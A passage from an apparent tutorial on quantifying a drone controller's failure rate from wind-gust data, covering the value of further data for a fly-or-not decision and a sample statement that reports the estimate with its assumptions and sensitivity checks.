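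These calculations assume that errors are small enough for the delta method. With larger errors or interacting parameters, the engineer can draw all the parameters from their posterior and calculate how much the variance of the log failure rate would fall, on average, if one parameter were known.

A smaller error is valuable only if it could change a decision. Suppose that in the original drone example, with 20 gusts, each episode earns the operator one ten-thousandth of what a failure costs. Flying is profitable only if the expected failure rate is below 10 in 100,000. The mean is 35 in 100,000, so the operator should not fly the drone.

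But there is a 63% probability that the true rate is below 10 in 100,000, and in that case the operator is giving up a profit. If the operator could learn σ exactly and then fly only when flying was profitable, the average gain per episode would be 4.9 hundred-thousandths of the cost of a failure. Over 10,000 episodes, wind data could therefore be worth at most about half the cost of one failure to this operator.

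Recording 80 more gusts would capture about 80% of this gain, because the new mean would have a 57% chance of falling below 10 in 100,000. More simulation would not help, since the formula for the drone's failure rate is already exact.

*Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* applies similar reasoning when the possible experiments include computer runs, laboratory tests and field measurements. For each experiment, its method predicts the possible results and calculates how much uncertainty about the failure probability would remain. Each choice can depend on earlier results. Planning the whole sequence in advance is difficult, so the method considers only the next experiment. This may undervalue an experiment that is useful only in combination with a later one.

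### A model statement

A reader can check a failure rate only if the report states what it assumes. For the running example, a short statement could read:

> The controller has a 35 in 100,000 chance of failing in its next episode at this site. Its long-run failure rate is uncertain, with a median of 4.2 in 100,000, a 90% interval from 0.027 to 160 in 100,000, and a 37% probability of exceeding 1 in 10,000. Over 10,000 episodes at this site, the expected number of failures is 3.5 and the chance of at least one is 45%. These estimates use twenty independent gusts recorded at the site, with an average squared strength of 1. The model assumes one gust per episode, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a constant but unknown standard deviation σ, and the controller fails if the gust exceeds 4. The prior is proportional to 1/σ. The figures come from exact formulas and contain no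 simulation error. Three other priors gave chances of 14, 66 and 73 in 100,000 for the next episode. The figures do not allow for gusts with heavier tails than a Gaussian, weather unlike that in the record, or failures from causes other than gusts. With Student t gusts (five degrees of freedom, standard deviation 1), the rate would be about 180 in 100,000.
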